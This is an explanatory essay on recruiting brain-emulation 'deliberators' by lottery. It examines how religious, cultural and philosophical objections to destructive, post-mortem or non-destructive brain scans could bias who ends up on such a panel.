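# Refusal to be brain-scanned and non-response bias in recruiting emulated deliberators

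## What an invitation to be scanned would ask

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology that would turn a person's brain into a computer model, called an emulation, detailed enough to think and answer as that person would. A few writers on the long-term future have suggested that emulations could spend what they would experience as centuries discussing and deciding what humanity ought to value, which living people don't have time to do. Emulations that take part are called emulated deliberators. Organisers who wanted the deliberators to represent humanity as a whole could choose people by lot, as governments do for citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people meet to advise on policy. Each person chosen would then have to agree to a brain scan that might destroy the brain, and some would refuse. It is unclear whether the refusals would be spread evenly across humanity or would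 exclude particular worldviews, meaning connected sets of beliefs about what a person is, what is sacred and what a good future would be.

### How a brain would become a program

Emulation would take three steps: preserve and scan a brain, reconstruct its cells and connections from the images, and run the reconstruction on a computer. What invitees would have to agree to depends mostly on the scan. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the mapping of brain structure as "an inherently destructive process". Laboratory staff fix the brain with chemicals, remove it and cut it into sections that are often only tens of nanometres thick. They image every section, usually under an electron microscope, because synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal to one another, are too small for less destructive instruments. Software traces each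 nerve fibre from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. Functional MRI, which hospitals use on living patients, leaves the brain intact but cannot pick out single neurons.

An organiser who asks people to be scanned could therefore be asking for very different things. A destructive scan takes the brain apart to record its structure, so a healthy volunteer who agreed to one would be agreeing to die, at least in the ordinary bodily sense. A post-mortem scan is a destructive scan done after the person has died of other causes, which makes the request closer to one for a brain donation. A non-destructive scan, which does not exist, would record enough detail for emulation and leave the person alive and unharmed.

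An invitation might ask for recordings of brain activity during life as well as a scan. A wiring map shows which neurons touch but not how strongly one acts on another, so Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to combine it with activity recordings from the same brain. Recording single cells requires implanted electrodes or fluorescent indicators. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every cell of a mammal's brain will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future, and they hope researchers will learn to infer function from structure instead. They don't discuss ethics or recruitment, but if researchers can't learn to do this, it seems that a volunteer might have to undergo invasive recording while alive.

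The copy might also be flawed. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, assume that emulation is feasible, but they point out that a reconstruction can miss synapses, which could erase or distort memories much as amnesia does. Simulating the person instead would not solve this. Zanichelli and colleagues define an emulation as a model that reproduces the brain's inner workings, whereas a simulation only needs to match the brain's outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary, which would most likely invent a childhood memory if asked about one that the diary leaves out.

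All of this is far off for humans. The largest complete brain maps are of fruit flies. The map of an adult female, finished in 2024, has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, according to a review of the field in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) ("Can one run a brain from a map of its connections?"). In September 2026 Google and its partners published a map of the male fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map to date according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues count only 104 fully checked neurons in it, out of roughly 16,000.

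Forecasts differ on when a complete map of the mouse brain will be ready. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* cites an estimate of another 10 to 15 years. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a way to finish the map in about five years for $100 million, and calls it plausible that a human emulation will run within the next few decades.

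Simulations built from brain maps are also less advanced than headlines suggest. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks, grooms and feeds, and announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Троицкий вариант — Наука explains how little of a fly brain model comes from measurement, using a model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024 as its example. The wiring and the number of contacts between neurons come from the map. A separate program predicts from images which chemical each synapse uses, and the model gives every neuron the same firing threshold and time constants because nobody can measure them cell by cell. Researchers tested the model's predictions about feeding in experiments with live flies, and only some were correct.

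The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and its wiring diagram is complete, yet scientists have not managed to emulate its brain activity, as the doctoral student Davy Deng told the McGovern Institute. So size is not the only obstacle. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* reports a simulated mouse cortex of nearly ten million neurons on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, but its builders used general databases of cell types and connections, so it appears to copy no particular mouse.

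### Why anyone would ask emulations to deliberate

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity, once safe from extinction, should take its time before committing to any one future, a period he called the Long Reflection. *For A Deep Reflection*, a blog essay defending the idea, notes that Ord did not mean it as an exact plan and concedes that a thousand-year freeze on progress is untenable. A reader objects in the comments that everyone might die during the reflection. The essay proposes AI as a remedy, since it might at some point achieve more reflection in a few years than people could in a millennium.

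Emulations are another way to shorten the wait. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagines "digital people" who could run perhaps thousands or millions of times faster than a living person. They could make copies of themselves to study a philosophical question in depth, discuss it and report back to the original. At a thousand times human speed, they could fit a thousand years of discussion into one year. Karnofsky's examples are mostly personal questions, such as what one wants from life, and he does not propose a panel to settle humanity's values. But he warns that a community of digital people could permanently lock in a government or an ideology, and he expects digital people to become so numerous and fast that they would probably determine what life is like for everyone else.

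Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* gives little attention to how people become digital. In its optimistic scenario, anyone who wants a scan can have one, and a few tens of thousands of people accept. The founding population therefore consists of people who were keen to be scanned. The scan must be non-destructive, since the copies exchange emails with the people they came from.

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Paul Christiano (2012) looked for a precise goal to give a powerful AI system. He proposed placing an emulation of one person in a hypothetical environment with enormous computing power and having the AI adopt whatever values the emulation eventually settled on. The AI would not have to run the emulation, only reason about what it would conclude. Christiano did not think this adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, and he added in a shorter post, *formalizing value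 extrapolation*, that nobody would want to run an AI with the values he laid out. His version would ask little of the person being emulated. As one commenter on that post describes it, the definition starts from neuroimaging data and relies on a hypothetical brute-force search for a model that fits them. That may be enough for a mathematical definition, but it does not explain how to build an emulation.

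Christiano expected that his emulation, which begins alone, would soon create a community to work alongside it, made up of copies of itself or emulations of others. One person would then choose all the rest. A later blog essay, *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), objects that the choice of brain would be "extremely controversial" and suggests simulating many brains, possibly all of them, to look for a consensus. Neither Christiano nor his critic proposes a lottery, but it is an obvious option for anyone who accepts the objection and cannot scan everybody.

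Earlier writing on who would become an emulation is mostly about work. The economist Robin Hanson described an economy of emulations in *The Age of Em* (2016). Oesterheld's *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations* summarises Hanson's expectation that roughly a thousand "clans" of copies would dominate it, each descended from one highly capable human. Competition would favour productive people and those who do not mind making short-lived copies of themselves. The second preference is the closest this literature comes to selection on beliefs about death. Oesterheld finds it "somewhat unclear" whether emulations would be more or less religious, because religious people are apparently more productive but less innovative. He also cautions that arguments of this kind should move anyone's probabilities by single percentage points at most. Hanson's selection happens through the labour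 market, whereas selection in a lottery would come from invited people deciding whether to be scanned, before any emulation existed.

### From lottery to panel

Suppose an organiser wants the panel, the group that finally deliberates, to resemble humanity. Recruitment would run roughly as follows.

1. An invitation lottery picks people at random, before anyone has agreed to anything.
2. The organiser tries to contact each of them.
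3. The people who receive the invitation accept it, refuse it or leave it unanswered. The share of invited people who agree is the acceptance rate.
4. Those who agreed undergo the scan, either soon or, if it is a post-mortem scan, after their deaths.
5. The organiser selects among them, probably by stratification, which means filling the panel by quotas so that it matches the population on chosen traits such as age, region or religion.
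6. The panel deliberates.

A decent organiser would select panel members before destructively scanning living volunteers, because otherwise some volunteers would give up their lives and then fail to get a seat. If the scans were post-mortem, the organiser could not know when the volunteers would die, and a panel that started soon would draw heavily on the old and the ill.

People are lost from this sequence for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Some never hear of the lottery because they have moved, are not on any register or live where post is not delivered. Better address lists and home visits can reach them, but do not help with people who have read and understood the invitation and said no. An unanswered letter is harder to classify, since it may mean a wrong address or a considered refusal.

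Refusals distort a panel only when agreeing to take part is linked to what the organiser wants to measure. The resulting difference between those who agree and the whole population is called non-response bias. Suppose a firm asks its 100 employees whether they have too much work, and 40 of them do. Only 10 of those 40 reply, because they have little time for questionnaires, while 30 of the other 60 reply. The firm counts 10 complaints in 40 replies and concludes that a quarter of its staff have too much work, when the true share is two-fifths. The low number of replies did not cause this error by itself. If one in four employees had replied from each group, the firm would have had only 25 replies, but 10 of them would have been complaints, which is the correct share.

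A very low acceptance rate for brain scans need not ruin a panel. If 99 people in 100 refused for reasons unrelated to their values, an organiser who sent enough invitations could still assemble a panel that represented humanity fairly well. But a refusal rate of only one in 20 would leave a small faith almost unrepresented if nearly all its members were among those who refused.

### Three views of a refusal

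The literature on emulation has no developed debate about people who would refuse a scan. Positions on refusal have to come from related debates about sortition (choosing members of public bodies by lot), surveys that many people decline to answer, and the donation of organs, bodies and brains. Applying these positions to emulated deliberators is always an inference.

A pessimist about recruitment would say that refusal must remove some worldviews whatever organisers do. Someone who believes that nobody may take a human body apart, or that an emulation would be a soulless imitation, objects to being scanned and emulated at all, and a larger fee or a kinder letter does not address that objection. On this view, quotas make the group look more representative than it is, because the few volunteers from a community that objects would tend to be members who do not share its objection or the view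 of the person behind it.

One reply is that recruitment design can repair this loss. Organisers could send more invitations to groups that often refuse, offer a scan after death to people who would never accept one in life, pay participants, and reserve seats for groups that would otherwise be underrepresented. How well this works depends on whether a group's volunteers think like its refusers on the questions the panel has to decide. A devout volunteer and a devout refuser may agree about duties to the poor but disagree about whether a copy can have a soul, and a panel on humanity's long-term values might have to rule on both.

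A third view accepts every fact the pessimist cites but denies that anything has gone wrong. The lottery gave everyone the same chance, and those who declined exercised the same freedom as people who stay home on election day, so their refusal needs no repair. Whether that is right depends on how free the choice was and what the refusers would have to live with afterwards, so acceptance rates cannot settle it. People who skip one election can vote in the next, but refusers might not get another chance, because a panel that fixed humanity's values for the long term might have no successor.

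## Religious and cultural reasons to refuse

A Catholic, Muslim or Jew who asked a religious authority whether to accept an invitation to be scanned would probably not get a settled answer. Scholars in all three faiths have ruled at length on suicide, autopsy, organ donation and burial, but very few have considered emulation. *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026) is the closest Vatican text. The International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican, published it with the approval of Pope Leo XIV. It is mostly about transhumanism, the movement that hopes to overcome ageing and death through technology, and mentions uploading only briefly. Among several worrying trends, it describes treating self-awareness as information that could move to digital media "more resistant than human flesh". Older texts don't mention emulation, so believers have to reason from rulings about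 other acts, and members of the same faith can reach different answers.

Believers might object to dying in the scan, to having the brain cut, to being copied, or to the authority the copy would have. A non-destructive scan would answer only the first two objections. Official teaching is only a rough guide to who would refuse, because many people ignore their religion's rules or don't know them.

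### Ending a life

Whether a destructive scan kills a healthy person depends on what a person is. Linssen and Lemmens (2016), in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety*, assume that the nervous system fully explains thought and experience, and conclude that an accurate enough simulation would capture the complete identity of the person scanned. Someone who agrees might think of the scan as a move to new hardware, but someone who disagrees would see it as a death followed by the launch of a program that resembles the deceased.

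Catholic teaching leaves little room for volunteering. The International Theological Commission writes of God, "Only He can decide who is born and who dies". It also reiterates that nobody may treat human beings as "a mere means or instrument to either the species or society", and a volunteer who died so that humanity could work out its values would seem to be such an instrument. The Catechism of the Catholic Church, the official summary of its doctrine, has a rule about the similar case of organ donation. Donating an organ can be good, but nobody may directly cause a donor's death or disabling mutilation, even to delay other people's deaths.

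A Catholic who wanted to accept a destructive scan could appeal to the principle of double effect, under which an act with a good aim may be permissible even if it also causes a foreseen death. Doctors use it to justify giving dying patients strong painkillers that might shorten their lives. But the principle forbids using the harm as the means to the good, and a destructive scan makes its record by taking the brain apart. A defender would have to say that the record requires only the cutting and that the death is a side effect. Most Catholic moralists would probably reject this, since the same argument would allow a surgeon to take a living donor's heart.

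Muslim jurists would probably reach the same verdict. They read the words "do not kill yourselves" in the Quran (4:29) as a ban on suicide. In 1988 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy in Jeddah, a body of jurists from Muslim-majority states, prohibited taking a vital organ, such as the heart, from a living donor. In Jewish law, saving a life overrides almost every commandment, but not the ban on murder. The rabbis of the Mishnah, a law code from around 200 CE, held that even closing a dying person's eyes while the soul was departing was bloodshed. So the objection seems to apply even if an organiser asks terminally ill Jews to undergo the scan only a few days before they would have died.

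A would-be volunteer can find more support in Buddhist stories. In one, the Buddha, in a previous life, gives his body to a starving tigress who is about to eat her cubs. Some Chinese Buddhists took such stories as a model and burned themselves as offerings, while others, including the seventh-century monk Yijing, condemned the practice. Under the monastic code, a monk loses his place in the order if he kills a human being or persuades someone to die. A monk who recommended a destructive scan to an invitee might therefore be breaking one of his gravest rules.

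Confucian classics also offer grounds both for refusing a destructive scan and for accepting one. At the start of the *Classic of Filial Piety*, Confucius tells his disciple Zengzi that we receive our bodies, down to the hair and skin, from our parents, and that filial piety begins with not daring to injure them. Yet in the *Analects* he praises people who give up their lives to achieve humaneness, and the philosopher Mencius writes that he would choose righteousness over life if he could not have both. Confucians have argued before about when self-injury is right. For centuries, some sons and daughters cut flesh from their thighs to make medicine for a sick parent. Emperors sometimes rewarded them, but the Tang dynasty writer Han Yu attacked the custom, partly because a child who died of the wound might leave the family without an heir. The strongest Confucian case for a destructive scan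 would treat the panel as a cause worth dying for, and it would probably be easier to make for someone whose parents are dead and whose children are grown.

An organiser who asked healthy people to undergo a destructive scan would therefore lose devout members of nearly every tradition, along with many non-religious people who want to live. Most of those who accepted would probably expect to wake up as the emulation. They would share a contested view of what a person is, even if they came from many countries and disagreed about politics.

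### Cutting the dead

Waiting for a natural death avoids the charge of killing, but brain tissue starts to decay soon after the heart stops, so an organiser would want to preserve it within hours. In several traditions, families are supposed to wash the body, watch over it or leave it alone during those same hours.

Muslims wash, shroud and pray over their dead and bury them quickly. In a hadith (a report of the Prophet Muhammad's words or actions) that Abu Dawud collected in the ninth century, breaking a dead person's bone is like breaking a living person's. Jurists draw from this a general rule against cutting corpses. They also accept that necessity can lift a prohibition, but they disagree about how far. Medieval jurists argued over whether to allow cutting open a dead woman to save a living foetus. The Hanafi and Shafi'i schools of law generally allowed it, but the standard Hanbali view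 did not. In the twentieth century the Pakistani mufti Muhammad Shafi rejected organ transplants even from the dead, because he held that the body is a trust from God and not ours to give away. The Islamic Fiqh Council in Mecca allowed dissection in 1987 for criminal investigations, for identifying diseases and for teaching medicine. In 1988 the Jeddah academy allowed transplants from the dead if the recipient's life or an essential bodily function depends on the organ and the deceased or the heirs have consented.

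The exception for teaching offers the best case for allowing a post-mortem scan, because dissection in a medical school saves no particular patient. A sympathetic jurist might extend it to other work that serves the public, provided that whatever remains is buried. But necessity is hard to claim for any one invitee, because the organiser drew the name by lot and can draw another. A better argument might be that Muslims as a community need someone on the panel. Islamic law has a category for duties that a few people can perform on behalf of everyone, such as praying at a funeral. A jurist could place the scan there, though this is an inference from the category and not a ruling.

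Jewish law also weighs duties to the dead against benefits to the living. Deuteronomy requires the burial of an executed criminal on the same day, and the rabbis extended the duty of prompt burial to all the dead. They also forbade disfiguring a corpse or benefiting from it. In the eighteenth century Yechezkel Landau, the chief rabbi of Prague, answered a question from London about whether doctors could examine the body of a man who had died after bladder stone surgery to learn how to treat later patients. Landau allowed an autopsy only if a patient who might benefit was already at hand, a standard that would rule out a scan meant to inform a deliberation decades away.

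The most helpful precedent for an organiser comes from Jerusalem, where Chief Rabbi Isaac Herzog agreed in the late 1940s that a new medical school could dissect the bodies of people who had consented in writing while alive, as long as the school kept the remains for eventual burial. An organiser could offer both consent and burial, although a brain cut into such thin slices would be awkward to bury. Rabbis also disagree about when death occurs. Israel's Chief Rabbinate accepted a form of brain death for heart transplants in 1986, while other leading authorities insist that the heart must stop. If a scanning team began work while a machine kept the donor's blood circulating, everyone who follows the stricter view would refuse.

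Catholics who reject a destructive scan in life could fairly easily accept having their brain cut up after death. The Catechism allows autopsies for scientific research, praises organ donation after death and permits cremation, since Catholics don't believe that God needs an intact corpse to raise the dead. Although the Catholic Church has published the most against transhumanism, it has one of the weakest objections to cutting up a corpse. A Catholic's reason to refuse a post-mortem scan would therefore have to be mainly about what the organiser planned to do with the record.

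Buddhists disagree about how soon consciousness leaves the body after death. Many Tibetan teachers hold that it can stay for up to about three days after breathing stops, and that disturbing the body during that time can harm the next rebirth. In China and Taiwan, Pure Land teachers commonly ask families to leave the body untouched for at least eight hours while companions chant the name of the Buddha Amitabha, in whose paradise followers hope to be reborn. Either wait could leave the brain too decayed to map. Theravada Buddhists, the majority in Thailand and Sri Lanka, traditionally hold that the next life begins immediately after death, which removes the reason to wait. Some Buddhists who might otherwise wait put compassion first. In Taiwan, the nun Cheng Yen, who founded the charity Tzu Chi, encourages her followers to donate their bodies for medical training. If organisers set a single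 quota for Buddhists, they could fill it with people who don't object to early preservation and not notice that Tibetan and Pure Land Buddhists were missing.

The main Confucian text on dying intact is a scene in the *Analects*. Zengzi, close to death, has his students uncover his hands and feet to show that he has kept his body whole, and tells them that he is now free of that worry. Readers usually take this as a lesson in guarding the body until death. But because Zengzi says he is now free of the worry, a permissive reader could argue that the duty to one's parents to keep the body whole ends when one dies, so a scan afterwards would not violate it.

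Māori custom raises a more specific objection, because the head is the most tapu part of the body. Tapu means sacred and therefore restricted, and Māori keep the head apart from food and other ordinary things. Relatives also stay with the dead person through the tangihanga, a funeral gathering that usually lasts several days. Someone who took the brain away to slice it would be removing part of the head while the family was still mourning. In the early nineteenth century, European traders bought preserved tattooed heads from Māori, often for muskets, and museums overseas acquired them. New Zealand's national museum, Te Papa, has run a programme since 2003 to bring these heads and other ancestral remains home. An overseas institute that asked for Māori brains would almost certainly remind people of that trade.

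Tapu does not necessarily forbid all contact. The Māori neuroscientist Melanie Cheung worked with donated human brain tissue at the University of Auckland, and in *Tikanga in the Laboratory* (2007) she and her colleagues discussed how to bring tikanga (Māori custom and correct practice) into that work. Building on this, the strongest permissive reading would be that a scan might be acceptable if Māori set the conditions, said the right prayers and brought the remains home. Families and iwi (tribes) would differ, and many would expect the family to have a say as well as the invitee.

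### Copying a person

Some believers would refuse even a non-destructive scan because of what the organiser would make from it.

The most developed Catholic argument that applies is in *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial intelligence from the Vatican's Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and Dicastery for Culture and Education. *Antiqua et Nova* says that spirit and matter in a human being "are not two natures united, but rather their union forms a single nature", so the soul is not a separate part stored inside the body. A commentator in Commonweal contrasts this union with the combination of software and hardware in a robot. Talk of uploading usually relies on the software picture, in which a mind is a program that could run on another machine. The International Theological Commission holds instead that the soul organises matter into a living human body. If that is right,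 a scan of the brain's structure would record something the soul organised, not the soul itself.

Both sides reject the idea that mind and body are separate things. Linssen and Lemmens need to reject it because a scan might miss a mind that was not physical. The Commission rejects it as unbiblical, and compares the wish to free people from their bodies to Gnosticism, a family of ancient religious movements that looked for salvation outside the material world. But Linssen and Lemmens think what matters about the body is a pattern of activity that any general-purpose computer could reproduce, while the Commission thinks it is the particular living body that a person receives.

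Linssen and Lemmens partly agree with the Catholic view. They argue that higher thought is so entangled with the brain's systems for sensing and moving that even an uploaded person would need a body, though that body could be robotic or simulated. This would probably not satisfy the Commission, which criticises people who think of their body as a possession they can remodel to taste.

*Dignitas Infinita* (2024), a declaration on human dignity by the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, gives another reason to doubt the copy. It starts from the classical definition of a person as an "individual substance of a rational nature", and counts the bodily functions that go with understanding and choosing as part of that rational nature. Vatican News (2024) quotes a later passage in which Christ, by becoming human, "confirmed the dignity of the body and soul". The Dicastery also insists that people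 keep their full dignity when they are unconscious and cannot use their abilities. By inference, reproducing all of someone's mental abilities in a program would not give the program that person's dignity, because the dignity does not come from the abilities.

A Catholic who wanted to accept could still find some grounds for doing so. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* contrasts AI that learns from data with human intelligence, which develops through years of living in a body and can learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset. An emulation of a 60-year-old would start with the memory of 60 such years, so this contrast does not easily apply to it. *Antiqua et Nova* also says that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", which leaves open whether it could in the future. And since Catholics believe that God creates each soul directly, a believer might hesitate to rule out that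 God could give one to an emulation. But that emulation would then be a new person who remembers the volunteer's life, not the volunteer. It could perhaps speak for the volunteer's views, as a close friend might.

According to the Quran (17:85), the spirit is God's affair and people have received only a little knowledge of it, which discourages Muslims from holding any confident theory about it. A stricter Muslim might also cite the hadith in which God commands the makers of images, on the Day of Judgement, to breathe life into what they made. The Jeddah academy banned human cloning in 1997, and a jurist might extend its reasoning from copying bodies to copying minds. Photography could serve as a permissive precedent. Early in the twentieth century the Egyptian mufti Muhammad Bakhit al-Muti'i allowed it because a camera captures an image of what God has created and does not create a rival.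 A scan also records what is already there, but the comparison gets weaker once somebody runs the record as an emulation, which can talk as a photograph cannot.

Buddhists are unlikely to object that a copy would lack a soul, because they deny that anyone has a permanent one. In *Gentle Bridges* (1992), a record of conversations with scientists, the Dalai Lama would not rule out that a stream of consciousness might enter a computer if the physical conditions and the karma were right. This supports the possibility of conscious machines more than uploading, because the stream that entered would not have to be the volunteer's.

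The Confucian classics give little guidance about copies that injure nobody, but Māori could object to even a harmless scan because of the data it produces. Te Mana Raraunga, a Māori data sovereignty network, regards data as a living taonga, or treasure, and wants Māori to govern data about Māori. A scan would therefore seem to raise the question of who may store, copy, alter or delete the result. Māori might accept an emulation that they controlled on servers in New Zealand but refuse the same emulation in a foreign data centre.

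Some religious people would eagerly accept a scan. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006 and independent of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, regards science and technology as among the means God has ordained for human exaltation, including immortality and resurrection. Its supporters don't have to favor uploading in particular. Its position has some support in Mormon scripture, where Joseph Smith, who founded the religion, taught that all spirit is a finer kind of matter. A Latter-day Saint therefore does not have to place the soul beyond the reach of physics. But another verse defines the soul as the spirit and the body together, which weakens the case for uploading. The nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox thinker Nikolai Fedorov held that humanity had a duty to resurrect all its ancestors by scientific means, though he meant as living bodies, not programs.

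A Mormon transhumanist who took a seat meant for a Latter-day Saint might agree more about what a person is with an atheist who expects to be uploaded than with most church members.

### Letting copies decide for humanity

Someone could accept every step up to this point and still object to the job of deliberating. The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education hold that only the human, not the machine, is a moral agent who can listen to conscience and follow it, and that humans should keep ultimate responsibility for decisions made with AI. They were not writing about emulations, but a Catholic who classes an emulation as a machine would have to conclude that a panel of emulations can't make moral judgements, however wise its report sounds.

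The International Theological Commission says the question of who may decide the destiny of all needs continuing discernment, and it does not assign the decision to anyone. It also holds that the work of becoming oneself, for a person or a society, is never finished within history. A panel meant to settle humanity's values for good would conflict with this even if its members were living bishops rather than emulations. But the Commission also wants international institutions with enough authority to reconcile the good of separate peoples with the good of humanity. On the most permissive reading, a Catholic might accept emulations as advisers to such an institution, so long as living people made the decisions and could reverse them.

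Muslims who believe that God has already revealed how people should live may object to asking a panel at all. In the Quran (12:40), Joseph tells his fellow prisoners that judgement belongs to God alone. But another verse (42:38) praises believers who conduct their affairs by consultation, and modern Muslim writers often cite it in support of elected assemblies. On that reading, a panel could discuss matters that revelation leaves open, and a Muslim might join partly to keep it to those matters.

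Jewish tradition gives more support to settling hard questions by argument. In a story in the Talmud, the main collection of rabbinic debate, a voice from heaven sides with one rabbi in a legal dispute. The others overrule it, because the Torah is no longer in heaven and they decide by majority. It is less clear whether an artificial person could be part of that majority. The Talmud also tells of a sage named Rava who made a man and sent him to Rabbi Zeira. When the man could not answer, Zeira recognised him as artificial and returned him to dust. Around 1700, Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi concluded that such a creature, a golem, could not count towards the ten men needed for communal prayer. He reasoned that Zeira would not have destroyed Rava's creature if doing so had been murder.

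Ashkenazi's ruling on the golem is probably the closest any traditional ruling comes to addressing the status of an emulated deliberator. It favours refusal. But the golem was recognised because it did not answer, so a lenient rabbi could argue that the ruling does not cover an emulation, which would speak and reason like the person it came from.

Some Māori would object to the lottery itself, because it picks individuals at random, whereas the authority to speak for an iwi traditionally depends on genealogy, standing and discussion among its members. A person drawn this way, and then copied, might have no right to speak for anyone else. Inviting the iwi to choose its own representative would fit custom better, but individuals would no longer be chosen by lottery.

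Refusals by people who object to the panel's authority would distort the panel most directly. A Jew who refuses only because of the burial rules may have ordinary views about the far future, which another Jew could probably represent. But if everyone who denies that copies have the right to settle humanity's values refuses, the panel loses the main opponents of its authority, and no improvement in scanning would bring them back.

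### How the three kinds of scan compare

In the table, "text" means a scripture, ruling or established teaching covers the underlying act, such as killing a donor or dissecting a corpse. "Inferred" means the entry applies such a source to a case it does not cover. None of the texts is a ruling on emulation, and every entry for the non-destructive scan is inferred.

| Tradition | Destructive scan of a living person | Post-mortem scan | Non-destructive scan |
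|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic | Forbidden, as directly causing a donor's death (text) | Cutting for research allowed (text); running the emulation doubtful (inferred) | Scan harmless, but the copy is not the person and should not decide for others (inferred) |
| Islamic | Forbidden, as suicide or as taking a vital organ (text) | Cutting forbidden except for necessity or recognised uses such as medical teaching (text); whether a scan qualifies is open (inferred) | Divided over copying what God created (inferred) |
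| Jewish | Forbidden, as bloodshed (text) | Strict view requires a patient at hand; lenient view accepts written consent and later burial (text); the lenient view might cover a scan (inferred) | Scan probably allowed; the emulation might not count as a person (inferred) |
| Buddhist | Precept against killing, but stories praise giving one's body (text); mostly refused (inferred) | Tibetan and Pure Land teachers ask for a wait, Theravada doctrine gives no reason for one (text); early preservation acceptable to some (inferred) | Few objections (inferred) |
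| Confucian | Injuring the body is unfilial, but dying for humaneness is admirable (text); mostly refused (inferred) | Uneasy, unless the duty to stay whole ends at death (inferred) | Few objections (inferred) |
| Māori | Refused, as a violation of the head's tapu (inferred) | The head is tapu and relatives stay with the dead (text); possible only under tikanga and with the family's agreement (inferred) | Depends on who controls the data and who may speak for the iwi (inferred) |
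| Mormon transhumanist | Divided (inferred) | Probably welcome (inferred) | Probably welcome (inferred) |

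## Bodily integrity, fear of death and distrust as reasons to refuse

Many non-religious people would also refuse to be scanned, for reasons that believers can share. They might expect the scan to kill them, object to anyone intruding on their bodies, worry about what would happen to the emulation, or distrust the organisers. Each reason would keep different people off the panel, and organisers could do more about some reasons than others.

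### Whether the volunteer would survive

A healthy person who fears dying in a destructive scan could argue as follows.

1. The scan destroys my brain, so I survive only if the emulation is me.
2. The emulation would not be me.
3. I have strong reason not to die while I am healthy.
4. So I have strong reason to refuse.

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, divides the question of survival into whether the emulation would be conscious and whether it would be the person who was scanned. Some philosophers think only living tissue can be conscious, while functionalists think anything with the right causal organisation can be. Chalmers leans towards functionalism and supports it with a thought experiment in which someone's neurons are replaced one at a time by chips that do exactly the same job, so the person's behaviour never changes. Consciousness would have to vanish when a single neuron was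 replaced, fade while the person went on insisting that nothing was different, or stay throughout. Chalmers finds the last option by far the most plausible, and infers that a good enough emulation would be conscious too.

*Everything and More*, a philosophical paper on the prospects of emulation, is more doubtful. It accepts that whatever plays the role of a belief may be a belief, but finds the same claim much less convincing for experiences such as seeing green. If the claim fails for experiences, an emulation might argue competently on the panel without experiencing anything. The volunteer would then be dead, even if the organisers were satisfied with the emulation.

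Even a conscious emulation might not be the person who was scanned, and Chalmers gives an argument for each side. Suppose a non-destructive scan of Dave produces a digital copy. Most people would say that the living man is still Dave and the copy is not. But if the copy isn't Dave while he is alive, it is hard to see how destroying his brain could turn it into him. Suppose instead that surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with circuits every month for 100 months. No single step seems to end his life, so he seems to survive them all. If he would also survive the same process over an hour or a few seconds, it is unclear why he would not survive an instant replacement.

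Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages of gradual replacement preserve the person's identity, and a scan skips them. The optimist's best reply is that after a non-destructive scan Dave survives as both the original and the upload. Chalmers leans towards optimism but says he would hesitate before a destructive scan. He is much more confident that a person would survive gradual replacement, but an organiser who can only scan brains by slicing them cannot offer that.

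Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) offers a way to reject the first premise. Parfit imagined that surgeons put the two halves of one person's brain into two bodies, and that both patients wake up. The original person can't be identical to both, because they are now two people. Yet this seems nothing like ordinary death, since either half alone would have counted as survival. Parfit concluded that what matters is not identity but psychological continuity, through such things as memory, intention and character, and an emulation could have that. His view also answers the argument, set out in *The multiplicity objection against uploading optimism* (2025), that uploading could produce many copies of you, that you cannot become many, and that you therefore cannot survive as even one. It answers this because continuity can hold between one person and several successors. But a volunteer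 with children would still have a reason to refuse under any theory of identity, including Parfit's, because the children would lose the parent who lives with them.

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 54% of the 1,016 professional philosophers who answered the question accepted or leaned towards the view that replacing a brain with a digital emulation is death, and 27% towards survival (PhilPeople, *Survey Results*). They were more evenly split on a teletransporter that rebuilds the body from new matter, with 40% for death and 35% for survival, so some of the pessimism about uploading seems to be about computers rather than copying. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) adjusted the uploading result for gender and specialism and counted people who skipped the question, which left 52% for death and 25% for survival. The respondents were mostly analytic philosophers from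 English-speaking countries, and they were not asked whether they would volunteer to be scanned.

In the same survey, Bourget and Chalmers also found that philosophers who expect to survive uploading tend to expect to survive teletransportation and to think that psychological continuity makes someone the same person. A panel of philosophers who expected to survive would therefore probably have too few members who reject that view of the self. It might still be fairly mixed on ethics and politics, because answers across the survey did not form large clusters of closely related views. A panel drawn from the general public might be less mixed, since many people's view of the self is part of their religion.

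An invitee who can't settle the philosophy still has to decide whether to be scanned. The philosopher Nick Agar argues in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* that uploading is imprudent because nobody can eliminate the risk that it fails. His argument is stronger the more the invitee has to lose. Suppose a woman expects 40 more good years and gives herself a one-in-four chance of waking up as the emulation. If she simply multiplies value by probability, life as an emulation would have to be worth more than 160 good years to her. If she had only a month to live, the threshold would be four good months. An emulation that deliberated for centuries might pass even the 160-year threshold, so Agar also needs to show that she shouldn't risk a good life for a much longer one.

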